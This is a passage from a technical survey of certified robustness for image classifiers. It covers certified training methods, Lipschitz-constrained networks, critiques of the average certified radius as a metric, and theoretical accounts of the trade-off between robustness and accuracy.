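All of these scores are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of choosing settings by their results on the test set. With 300 tries, some networks score well on that set by luck. They repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images as a separate validation set. The new fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. However, if these networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, the smaller training set explains part of the drop.

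Chance also affects the comparison between methods, because each configuration had only one training run during the search and repeated runs varied by up to half a point. SABR and MTL-IBP are therefore effectively tied at 2/255, where their certified accuracies differ by 0.1 points.

### Training on each image's own radius

Certified training at a fixed radius sets the same target distance for every image. An image that could be certified only up to 1/255 still incurs a large loss when the training radius is 8/255, and reducing that loss may worsen the predictions for other images. Using each image's certified radius as the training objective avoids this common target.

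Hein and Andriushchenko's radius is a margin divided by a slope, so one way to enlarge it is to reduce the slope. Their cross-Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the scores,

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average of } \|\nabla s_c(x) - \nabla s_k(x)\|_2^2,$$

over training images $x$ and pairs of labels $c$ and $k$. In a linear classifier these gradients are the same everywhere, so for a given margin the penalty acts directly on the exact distance. In a neural network, the penalty controls the slope only at the training images, not in the balls around them.

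Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, instead computed the interval-based radius of every image during training. Their method, ACERT, increases $\epsilon$ until the lower bound on the margin reaches zero. A numerical root finder usually needs only two to four steps for this, and the radius may not exceed a preset cap. The network then trains on the interval loss at that radius. Write $\underline{m}(\theta, \epsilon)$ for the bound with weights $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ for the radius at which it is zero. By the implicit function theorem,

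$$\nabla_\theta R = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \underline{m}}{\partial \underline{m} / \partial \epsilon}.$$

The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so the denominator is negative. A step that raises the bound at the current radius therefore also increases the radius.

With two labels, this loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for every correctly classified image whose radius is below the cap, however small the radius, because the bound on the margin is zero at that radius. A misclassified image has a radius of zero, so its loss is the ordinary clean loss, which is above 0.69. Misclassified images therefore have the largest losses, whereas interval training at a fixed radius can give an equally large loss to a correctly classified image that is hard to certify.

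Nurlanov and colleagues report the ACR as a share of the cap, which was 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their ACR converted to brightness steps of 1/255.

| Training | Clean-loss weight $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy | ACR in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0 | 45.4% | 3.40 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.4% | 3.74 |
| IBP | 0 | 48.9% | 3.63 |
| IBP | 0.8 | 62.8% | 3.58 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.2% | 3.68 |
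| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.6% | 3.63 |

Compared with IBP at $\kappa = 0$, ACERT raised clean accuracy by 13 points and the average radius slightly. But changing $\kappa$ to 0.8 raised IBP's clean accuracy almost as much and reduced its average radius by only 0.05 steps. Compared with IBP at this setting, ACERT with $\kappa = 0.25$ had 1.8 points higher clean accuracy and a 0.05-step larger average radius. ACERT's advantage was larger for networks with high clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy, its average radius was about 1.6 steps, compared with 0.8 for IBP.

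Nurlanov and colleagues certified every network with interval bounds, which probably understates SABR's radii because SABR trains networks for a stronger verifier. ACERT's radii might also be larger with such a verifier. Radii were capped at 8.8/255, so an image that is robust far beyond that counts no more than one that just reaches it. ACERT's training step took about 3.3 times as long as IBP's.

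### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another way to make proofs easy is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Multiplying the layers' constants gave loose bounds for ordinary networks, but the product can be tight when every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. According to *LiST* (2026), earlier certified defences usually fixed the constant at 1.

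In the $\ell_2$ norm, the difference between two scores of such a network changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance. An image therefore has a certified radius of $m/\sqrt{2}$ if the score of its predicted label exceeds every other score by at least $m$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this certificate requires only a single pass through the network. It is also deterministic, unlike a certificate from smoothing.

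Training can reduce an ordinary network's cross-entropy by scaling up the weights, without moving the decision boundary. This isn't possible when the network's Lipschitz constant is constrained to 1, so training can increase a margin only by increasing the certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the result as explicit control over the balance between accuracy and robustness.

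One such control is a factor $t$ that multiplies the scores before the loss. With two labels and a margin of $m$, the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-tm})$. At $t = 1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is only 1.1 times as large for a misclassified image with a margin of $-0.1$ as for a correctly classified one with a margin of 0.1, so training can leave the first image misclassified to enlarge the margins of several correct images. At $t = 50$ it is 148 times as large, and training concentrates on getting the label right. Increasing $t$ therefore favours clean accuracy over large radii. This trade-off remains even when the bound is tight.

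Keeping the matrices orthogonal used to take a lot of computation, which limited the size of these networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix by multiplying it by another that is very nearly a rotation, and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

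These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at three $\ell_2$ radii, without extra training data. AOL is a design from 2022, and BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
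| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Up to that radius, the area under its curve is 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the larger LipNeXt, but AOL's curve falls half as fast as LipNeXt's at the end. If both curves kept falling at their final rates until they reached zero, the average certified radius would be about 0.48 for AOL and 0.36 for LipNeXt. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that the average could be higher for a network whose clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

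Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data improved all of the larger LipNeXt's accuracy figures, raising clean accuracy to 88.2% and certified accuracy at 108/255 to 54.9%. Without these images, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, where images are more plentiful, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

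Clean accuracy was much lower when the loss used a larger target radius. On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two test radii, setting the largest radius in the loss to 1.5 times the test radius. Their two-billion-parameter network for radius 36/255 had 57.0% clean accuracy and certified 41.2% of images at that radius. The network trained for radius 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and certified 22.4% of images at radius 1. Smoothing does better at radius 1. The Gaussian ResNet-50 with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified 37.2% of images there and had 57.2% clean accuracy, though each of its certificates took 100,000 passes instead of one.

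## Tests of the average radius as a score

Zhai and colleagues adopted the average certified radius (ACR) because it ranks two classifiers even when their radius-accuracy curves cross. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* and call the ACR the more suitable metric.

Ranking classifiers by a single number requires weighting the radii somehow, and the ACR weights them all equally. Dividing the ACR by the largest certifiable radius gives the expected certified accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to that radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is 1.91.

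Ranking classifiers by ACR can give odd results, as Qiao and colleagues' own tests show. They tested classifiers on images that differ systematically from the training images, using $\sigma = 0.12$. On DomainNet, a collection of images in several visual styles, their Gaussian baseline classified 33% of images correctly and certified 19% at radius 0.45, for an ACR of 0.1223. The consistency method certified 27% at every listed radius from 0 to 0.45, for an ACR of 0.1234, so it ranked higher despite its lower accuracy.

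With this noise level and 100,000 copies, no radius can exceed 0.457, and 27% of 0.457 is 0.1234. Almost every image that the consistency classifier got right therefore had the largest possible radius. A classifier that gave every image the same label would produce this curve if 27% of the test images had that label. A classifier that relied on a feature that noise can't hide, such as the overall colour, would also produce it. All the DomainNet percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so the difference between 0.1223 and 0.1234 means little in itself. Qiao and colleagues could rank their own method without the average, because it certified the most images at every listed radius except 0.45.

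Sun and colleagues, who compared the six smoothing methods, argue that researchers should stop using the ACR for smoothing. They surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these claimed the best results so far with a customised model. Seven of the ten based the claim on the ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

### A constant classifier with an unlimited average

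Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an ACR as large as anyone likes, given enough noisy copies. The proof is short:

1. Take a test set with $T$ inputs and $K$ labels. At least one label belongs to $T/K$ or more of the inputs. Let the classifier always return that label.
2. Every noisy copy gets the same label, so each correctly classified input has the largest radius that $N$ copies can certify, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$.
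3. The other inputs count as zero, so the ACR is at least $\frac{\sigma}{K}\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$.
4. As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$ grows without limit. The ACR exceeds a target $M$ once

$$N > \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \Phi(MK/\sigma)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common labels, a constant classifier cannot in practice match the ACR of CAT-RS. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies per image, its ACR is 0.19, compared with 0.757 for CAT-RS, and it would need about $10^{52}$ copies per image to reach 0.757. With only two equally common labels, its ACR would be 0.95 at 100,000 copies.

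The certificates in this example are all correct, and a better proof would only raise the classifier's score further, because its flipping distance is infinite. The problem is that the score averages a distance with no upper limit. A cap on the radius, like the one Nurlanov and colleagues used for interval training, would limit a constant classifier's score to $1/K$ of the cap on a balanced test set with $K$ classes.

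### Rankings that depend on the budget

Sun and colleagues also use the constant classifier to show that which classifier ranks higher can depend on the number of noisy copies. In one example, the test set has two equally common labels, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. One classifier always returns the same label, so it is right on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with $p_A = 0.9$.

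With 50 copies, the constant classifier gets 50 hits on each input it classifies correctly. The lower limit on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/50}$, or 0.871, which gives a radius of 1.13 on half the inputs and an ACR of 0.565. The accurate classifier gets 45 hits out of 50 on a typical input, which gives a lower limit of 0.707 and a radius of 0.544. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for the usual budget.

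| Copies ($N$) | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR with $p_A = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The lead changes twice. With more copies, the accurate classifier's radius approaches $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and stops there, while the constant classifier's keeps growing.

These figures assume that exactly 90% of the copies are hits on every input. In a real test the count would vary by chance. A rough calculation suggests that this variation would raise the accurate classifier's average at $N = 200$ to about 0.915, just ahead of the constant classifier. The constant classifier would take the lead by $N = 250$, so the argument still holds with a slightly different $N$.

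Sun and colleagues find it counterintuitive that a constant classifier with $p_A = 1$ on half the data counts as more robust than one with $p_A = 0.9$ on all of it. But against an attacker with a budget of 1.5, the constant classifier has half its inputs certified, given 200 copies or more, and the other has none. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 would therefore also rank the constant classifier first.

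The budget has a smaller effect on trained classifiers. Converting Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curves at $\sigma = 0.5$ to a budget of 100 copies gives an ACR of roughly 0.28 for Gaussian training and 0.34 for CAT-RS. Gaussian training still has the lower ACR, but by about 18% instead of 26%.

### How steeply the radius grows

At a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues' main objection is that the ACR gives far more credit for improving easy inputs, which have $p_A$ near 1, than hard ones. The slope of the radius is

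$$\frac{dR}{dp_A} = \frac{\sigma}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. At $p_A = 0.5$ the slope is $2.5\sigma$. At the largest value that 100,000 copies can certify, it is about $3{,}600\sigma$, or 1,400 times as steep. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. That is worth as much as raising $p_A$ on another image from 0 to 0.76, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 is worth nothing.

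Sun and colleagues acknowledge that easy inputs aren't easier to improve just because improving them raises the average radius a lot. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining errors. The steep increase in radius also depends on measuring progress in $p_A$, since an extra 0.1 of radius adds the same amount to the average whichever correctly classified image it protects. The disagreement is about whether extra distance around an image that is already safe should count as much as extra distance around a fragile one.

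For many uses, a high average certified radius (ACR) shouldn't make up for failure on hard inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise some difficult faces. In a summary for general readers, they warn that ignoring hard data could make a system unfair. Their experiments use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and don't test whether the neglected images belong to particular groups of people.

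### Easy and hard images in training

Training methods optimise substitutes for the ACR, so they may not necessarily favour easy inputs as the ACR does. To check, Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of $p_A$ for each method. Certified accuracies give the same information, because each radius corresponds to one value of $p_A$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, a radius of 1.0 requires a lower limit of 0.977 on $p_A$. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images in each range of that limit.

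| Method | Wrong or uncertified | 0.50–0.84 | 0.84–0.977 | 0.977–0.9987 | Above 0.9987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 35.3 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Consistency | 35.9 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| CAT-RS | 37.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 27.1 |

The newer methods have fewer images in the middle and more at both ends. These are net changes between separately trained networks, so they don't show what happened to any one image. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern at other noise levels and on ImageNet, except for CAT-RS on ImageNet at $\sigma = 1.0$.

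They also measured each image's influence on the network's weights by the length of its loss gradient. Here an image counts as easy if its $p_A$ is above one half and hard if below. All networks used $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Method | Easy images | Hard images | Easy divided by hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
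| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Cross-entropy on noisy copies gives a low ratio because an image that the network already gets right has a small loss and a small gradient. All four newer methods have a higher ratio, and the ratio for CAT-RS, which was designed to treat easy and hard images differently, is far from the rest. Among the other three, the ratio predicts the ACR poorly, since consistency training has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR. The length of a gradient also doesn't show which way it changes the weights, so this evidence is weaker than the change in the distribution of $p_A$.

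### A deliberate exploit

If a preference for easy images is enough to raise the ACR, a method that openly neglects the hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues built one by adding three steps to Gaussian training:

- **Drop hard images.** After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, estimate $p_A$ for every training image from 100 noisy copies. Discard those below 0.5 (at $\sigma = 0.25$) or 0.4 (at higher noise). This left 91%, 80% and 58% of the CIFAR-10 training images at the three noise levels.
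- **Reweight the rest.** Every ten epochs, compute an approximate radius for each image from 16 copies, and draw images with larger radii more often. An image with 16 hits out of 16 is drawn about 1.6 times as often as one at the minimum weight.
- **Search for hard noise.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, change the noise in up to six gradient steps until the label is wrong, keeping the noise's length fixed. Copies that are already misclassified stay as they are.

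The noise search keeps the length of each noise vector fixed so that each replacement is as probable as the noise it replaces, since the Gaussian density depends only on length. As a group, however, the chosen samples are no longer typical of Gaussian noise, because they concentrate in the rare directions where the network fails. Ordinary sampling would seldom reach these directions when $p_A$ is close to 1.

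On CIFAR-10, the exploit had the highest ACR at all three noise levels, with 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Only the last lead is convincing, because over three runs the exploit averaged 0.561 at $\sigma = 0.25$, slightly below the published CAT-RS network, and 0.759 at $\sigma = 0.5$, only 0.002 above it. The exploit's clean accuracy was 4.7, 9.4 and 9.5 points below that of Gaussian training.

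For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues skipped the reweighting to save time and used a ready-made Gaussian network to pick the hard images. The exploit still recovered 94.6%, 96.5% and 85.2% of the best method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training.

Their tests of the separate steps give less straightforward results. The tests used CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, with the stronger of the two published Gaussian baselines.

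| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7% | 23.7% | 0.562 |
| Drop hard images | 68.4% | 29.0% | 0.627 |
| Reweight | 68.1% | 31.7% | 0.662 |
| Drop and reweight | 68.5% | 32.4% | 0.672 |
| Search for hard noise | 63.4% | 34.5% | 0.701 |
| All three | 59.3% | 38.9% | 0.760 |

Dropping and reweighting together raised the ACR by 20% and increased the number of images certified at every listed radius above zero, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Perhaps the network would have misclassified most of the dropped images anyway and could fit the others better without them. The large loss of accuracy appears only when the noise search is added, although at $\sigma = 1.0$, where far more images fall below the threshold, dropping them alone lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

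The noise search also shows that neglect raises the ACR only up to a point. As the maximum number of search steps rose from 2 to 10, clean accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.1%, and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. The ACR peaked at 0.760 with six steps and then fell to 0.732. With four steps, the ACR was 0.752 and clean accuracy was 62.0%, so choosing the network with the highest ACR lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises the ACR by only 0.008.

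The exploit shows that favouring easy images is enough to get a high ACR, but not that earlier methods got theirs this way. Its most effective step resembles the attacks in SmoothAdv and CAT-RS. Sun and colleagues accept that the earlier methods, like their own, certify more images at large radii, and that the field has made real progress. They want researchers to re-evaluate these methods with better metrics rather than discard them.

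### Which images are in the test set

A mean radius also depends on which images are tested. In the two-label example with 200 copies, the constant classifier scores 0.913 if half the inputs have the label it predicts, 1.10 if 60% do, and 0.73 if 40% do.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, raised this problem before the ACR was in wide use. Even a perfect classifier has some inputs close to its boundary, so a test set with many of them gives a low mean and a test set with few gives a high one. They proposed to divide each radius by a measure of how easy the input is. For logistic regression with two labels, the cross-entropy loss of an input with margin $m$ is $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Solving for the margin gives

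$$m = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1).$$

The radius is $m/\|\beta\|$, where $\beta$ is the difference between the two labels' weights. Dividing it by $m$ gives $1/\|\beta\|$, which is the same for every correctly classified input.

If $\|\beta\| = 2$ and three inputs have margins of 1, 3 and 5, their radii are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The mean radius is 1.0 for the two hardest inputs and 2.0 for the two easiest, but the corrected score is 0.5 for any selection. Deep networks have no such formula, but Giraudon and colleagues argue from experiments that the radius still grows roughly in proportion to $-\log(e^{\ell} - 1)$.

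The correction has the serious side effect of making the score depend on the network's confidence. Multiplying all the network's output scores by ten enlarges the margins without moving the boundary, so the corrected score drops from 0.5 to 0.05. Two networks with identical flipping distances can therefore get very different corrected scores. With more than two labels, a correct answer can also have a probability below one half, which makes the divisor negative.

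Later measurements support the premise that difficult inputs lie close to the boundary. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated $\ell_\infty$ distances to the boundary for a standard 18-layer image network, using a fast one-step attack that does not certify them. The median distance was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Adversarial training raised these medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005.

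An ordinary network's misclassified images usually lie so close to the boundary that counting their distances as zero makes little difference to the average. The constant classifier is the opposite extreme, since its misclassified images are infinitely far from any boundary. Yan and Weng want to use the distance to warn users of mistakes, but the distances of correct and misclassified images overlap. A randomly chosen correct image had a larger distance than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 83% of the time, and adversarial training didn't improve this, because it increased the distances of both groups.

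### Scores that could replace the average

When the budget and $\alpha$ are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting, at each radius, the best certified accuracy over all noise levels, as in the earlier comparison of Gaussian training with CAT-RS. But these values come from several classifiers, so no single classifier achieves the whole curve.

The exploit would still have won under this score. With the best $\sigma$ at each radius, it certified more CIFAR-10 images than any of the six other methods at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5, by margins of 0.1 to 1.9 points. Its weakness shows only in clean accuracy. Either the recommended score favours much the same classifiers as the ACR, or the exploit improves robustness more than the word "exploit" implies. The results for dropping and reweighting support the second explanation, at least at moderate noise.

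When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of $p_A$, measured with a large $N$ such as 100,000. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for a smaller $N$ without running the network again. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.01$, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a $p_A$ of about 0.81. The exploit reaches that value on 31.6% of test images, so its certified accuracy at that radius should be about the same.

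One classifier is better than another on this measure if it has a larger share of images above every value of $p_A$ from 0.5 to 1. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the exploit is better than CAT-RS, which is better than SmoothAdv and consistency training. But Gaussian training always has the largest share of images above values of $p_A$ between 0.5 and about 0.65, so none of the newer methods is better than it on this measure. At a fixed $\sigma$, the distribution of $p_A$ contains the same information as the radius-accuracy curve, so classifiers whose curves cross are as hard to rank as they were in 2020.

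Ranking the classifiers requires deciding how much each radius matters. The next table applies four weightings to the CIFAR-10 classifiers with $\sigma = 0.5$. All the scores except the ACR use linear interpolation between the published points.

| Weighting | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on radii up to 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.283 | 0.273 |
| Equal weight on radii up to 1.0 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.495 |
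| Equal weight on all radii (the ACR) | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| Equal weight on values of $p_A$ from 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 53% | 51% |

Gaussian training leads in the first row, CAT-RS in the second and the exploit in the third. For a user who cares only about radii up to 0.5, however, $\sigma = 0.25$ is a better choice, and the exploit leads again at that setting, with 0.343 against 0.331 for Gaussian training.

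*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the average in the last row to predict how much certified accuracy falls with fewer copies. As a score, this average can never exceed 100%, so a constant classifier gets only $1/K$ on a balanced test set. In the two-label example, the accurate classifier would score 80% and the constant one 50%. CAT-RS still beats Gaussian training on this scale, but its lead shrinks from 35% to about 5%. Most of CAT-RS's lead in ACR therefore depends on how much value the ACR places on large radii.

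### The average since the 2025 audit

The audit does not seem to have drawn a published rebuttal, and practice since then has been mixed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (September 2025) still treats the average radius as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) evaluates accuracy at chosen radii, as do Sun and colleagues in their work on dual smoothing. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports the share of correct answers with radii above several fixed values, and the share of inputs with any positive radius.

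*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defends certified accuracy by arguing that a classifier that always predicts the majority class can't score high unless it is also correct. This is weak protection on unbalanced data. If 90% of network traffic is harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless has 90% certified accuracy at every radius the budget allows.

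*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) still uses the average certified radius, but under another name. For each method, it chooses the noise level that gives the largest area under the certified-accuracy curve, which is the average certified radius. The paper uses the abbreviation ACR for "absolute certified accuracy" at a given radius.

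## Mathematical accounts of why accuracy falls

Loose bounds explain part of the accuracy that certified training costs, and a score that ignores hard inputs encourages training to give up more. Accuracy might still fall if researchers knew every flipping distance exactly and used a fair score. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity that helps to separate the causes. An attacker who can move an input by up to $\epsilon$ gets a wrong answer if the classifier was wrong already, or if it was right but the boundary is within reach. Hence

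$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error},$$

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a flipping distance of at most $\epsilon$.

Reducing the boundary error can raise the clean error. Suppose the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10, and the right label is B from 4.9 to 5.1 and A everywhere else. A classifier that gets every input right has boundaries at 4.9 and 5.1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the inputs from 4.4 to 5.6 are within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so the boundary error is 12%. A classifier that always returns A has no boundary, so its robust error equals its clean error, which is 2%. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the two labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A perfectly accurate classifier then has a robust error of 100%, and one that always returns the same label has a robust error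 of 50%.

Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for predictions that change when an attack alters the image. Raising the weight of this penalty on CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, moved the two errors in opposite directions:

| Penalty weight | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

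The robust errors were measured with an attack, so the true boundary errors may be larger. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same increase in weight lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

Whether accuracy has to fall depends on the data, and the identity alone doesn't make a loss unavoidable. If an empty gap wider than $2\epsilon$ separates the classes, the boundary can run through the middle of the gap and both errors can be zero.

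### A model in which accuracy has to fall

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the many weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

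With 1,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of the 1,000 features has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(3.16)$, or 99.9%.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can flip the sign of this average by shifting every weak feature by the size of the average, typically 0.1. Flipping the sign of the strong feature requires shifting it by 1. The next table gives exact mean distances for these two classifiers and two combinations of them, counting wrong decisions as zero.

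| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean $\ell_\infty$ distance | Mean $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.92% | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| Most accurate combination of all features | 99.97% | 0.11 | 3.25 |
| Weak average plus 0.1 times the strong feature | 97.5% | 0.17 | 1.82 |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Switching from the weak average to the strong feature lowers accuracy by five points and multiplies the mean $\ell_\infty$ distance by 9.5. The radius-accuracy curves cross at a radius of about 0.048. All four classifiers are linear, so their distances are exact and loose proofs do not affect the result.

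The ranking reverses in $\ell_2$. Moving 1,000 features by 0.1 each is a small change in $\ell_\infty$, but its $\ell_2$ norm is 3.2, so the accurate classifiers are also the robust ones. Something else must therefore contribute to the accuracy lost in the smoothing experiments, whose radii are in $\ell_2$, and to the lower clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues measured on real images after adversarial training in $\ell_2$, because this model can't explain either loss.

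A cleverer classifier can't avoid the trade-off in $\ell_\infty$. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is $\delta$, accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the strong feature equals the label. With $p = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore keeps at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% keeps at most 76%.

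The 19 comes from two kinds of input, the first 19 times as common as the second. The first has label $+1$ and a strong feature of $+1$, and the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each of its weak features. This makes it statistically identical to the second, an unaltered input with label $-1$ whose strong feature is wrongly $+1$, so whenever a classifier is right about one it is wrong about the other. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

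*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to this attack, arguing from a version with only two features that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection has some force with 1,000 features too. After the shift, a typical input is about 25 million times as likely to have come from the other class as from its original one, even when its strong feature still equals the original label. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore choosing the more likely class for the altered input. The new answer counts as an error only if the correct label is taken to be the original input's.

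The model resembles real data in one respect. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, ordinary training produced a robust classifier if it used only the features that correlated well with the label. Adding more weakly correlated features raised accuracy and reduced robustness.

### Classes that lie far apart

Wang and colleagues attribute a classifier's fragility to the data, a shortage of training examples, or the training algorithm. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, illustrates the third. Suppose every input in a region has label A with probability 95% and B otherwise. The best classifier always returns A there and can be robust. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right 90.5% of the time, but as the training set grows, examples with label B appear closer and closer to each input, so the smallest change that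 flips the classifier's prediction shrinks to zero. A majority vote among enough neighbours removes this fragility.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the data do not cause the fall in accuracy in image classification. For each of four datasets, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between the closest two training images with different labels. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

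| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Closest pair with different labels | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Test images were at least as far from training images with other labels.

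Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. An input from class A is at distance 0 from A and at least $2r$ from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, it is less than $r$ from A and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays the same.

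The classifier in this proof needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, whereas a real classifier has only the training images. A new picture of a dog could be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a cat and 0.30 from the nearest training image of a dog. This is consistent with the measured separation, but a classifier that used the label of the nearest training image would misclassify the picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They still expect that high accuracy and robustness are possible on the test sets, because close pairs are too rare to appear there.

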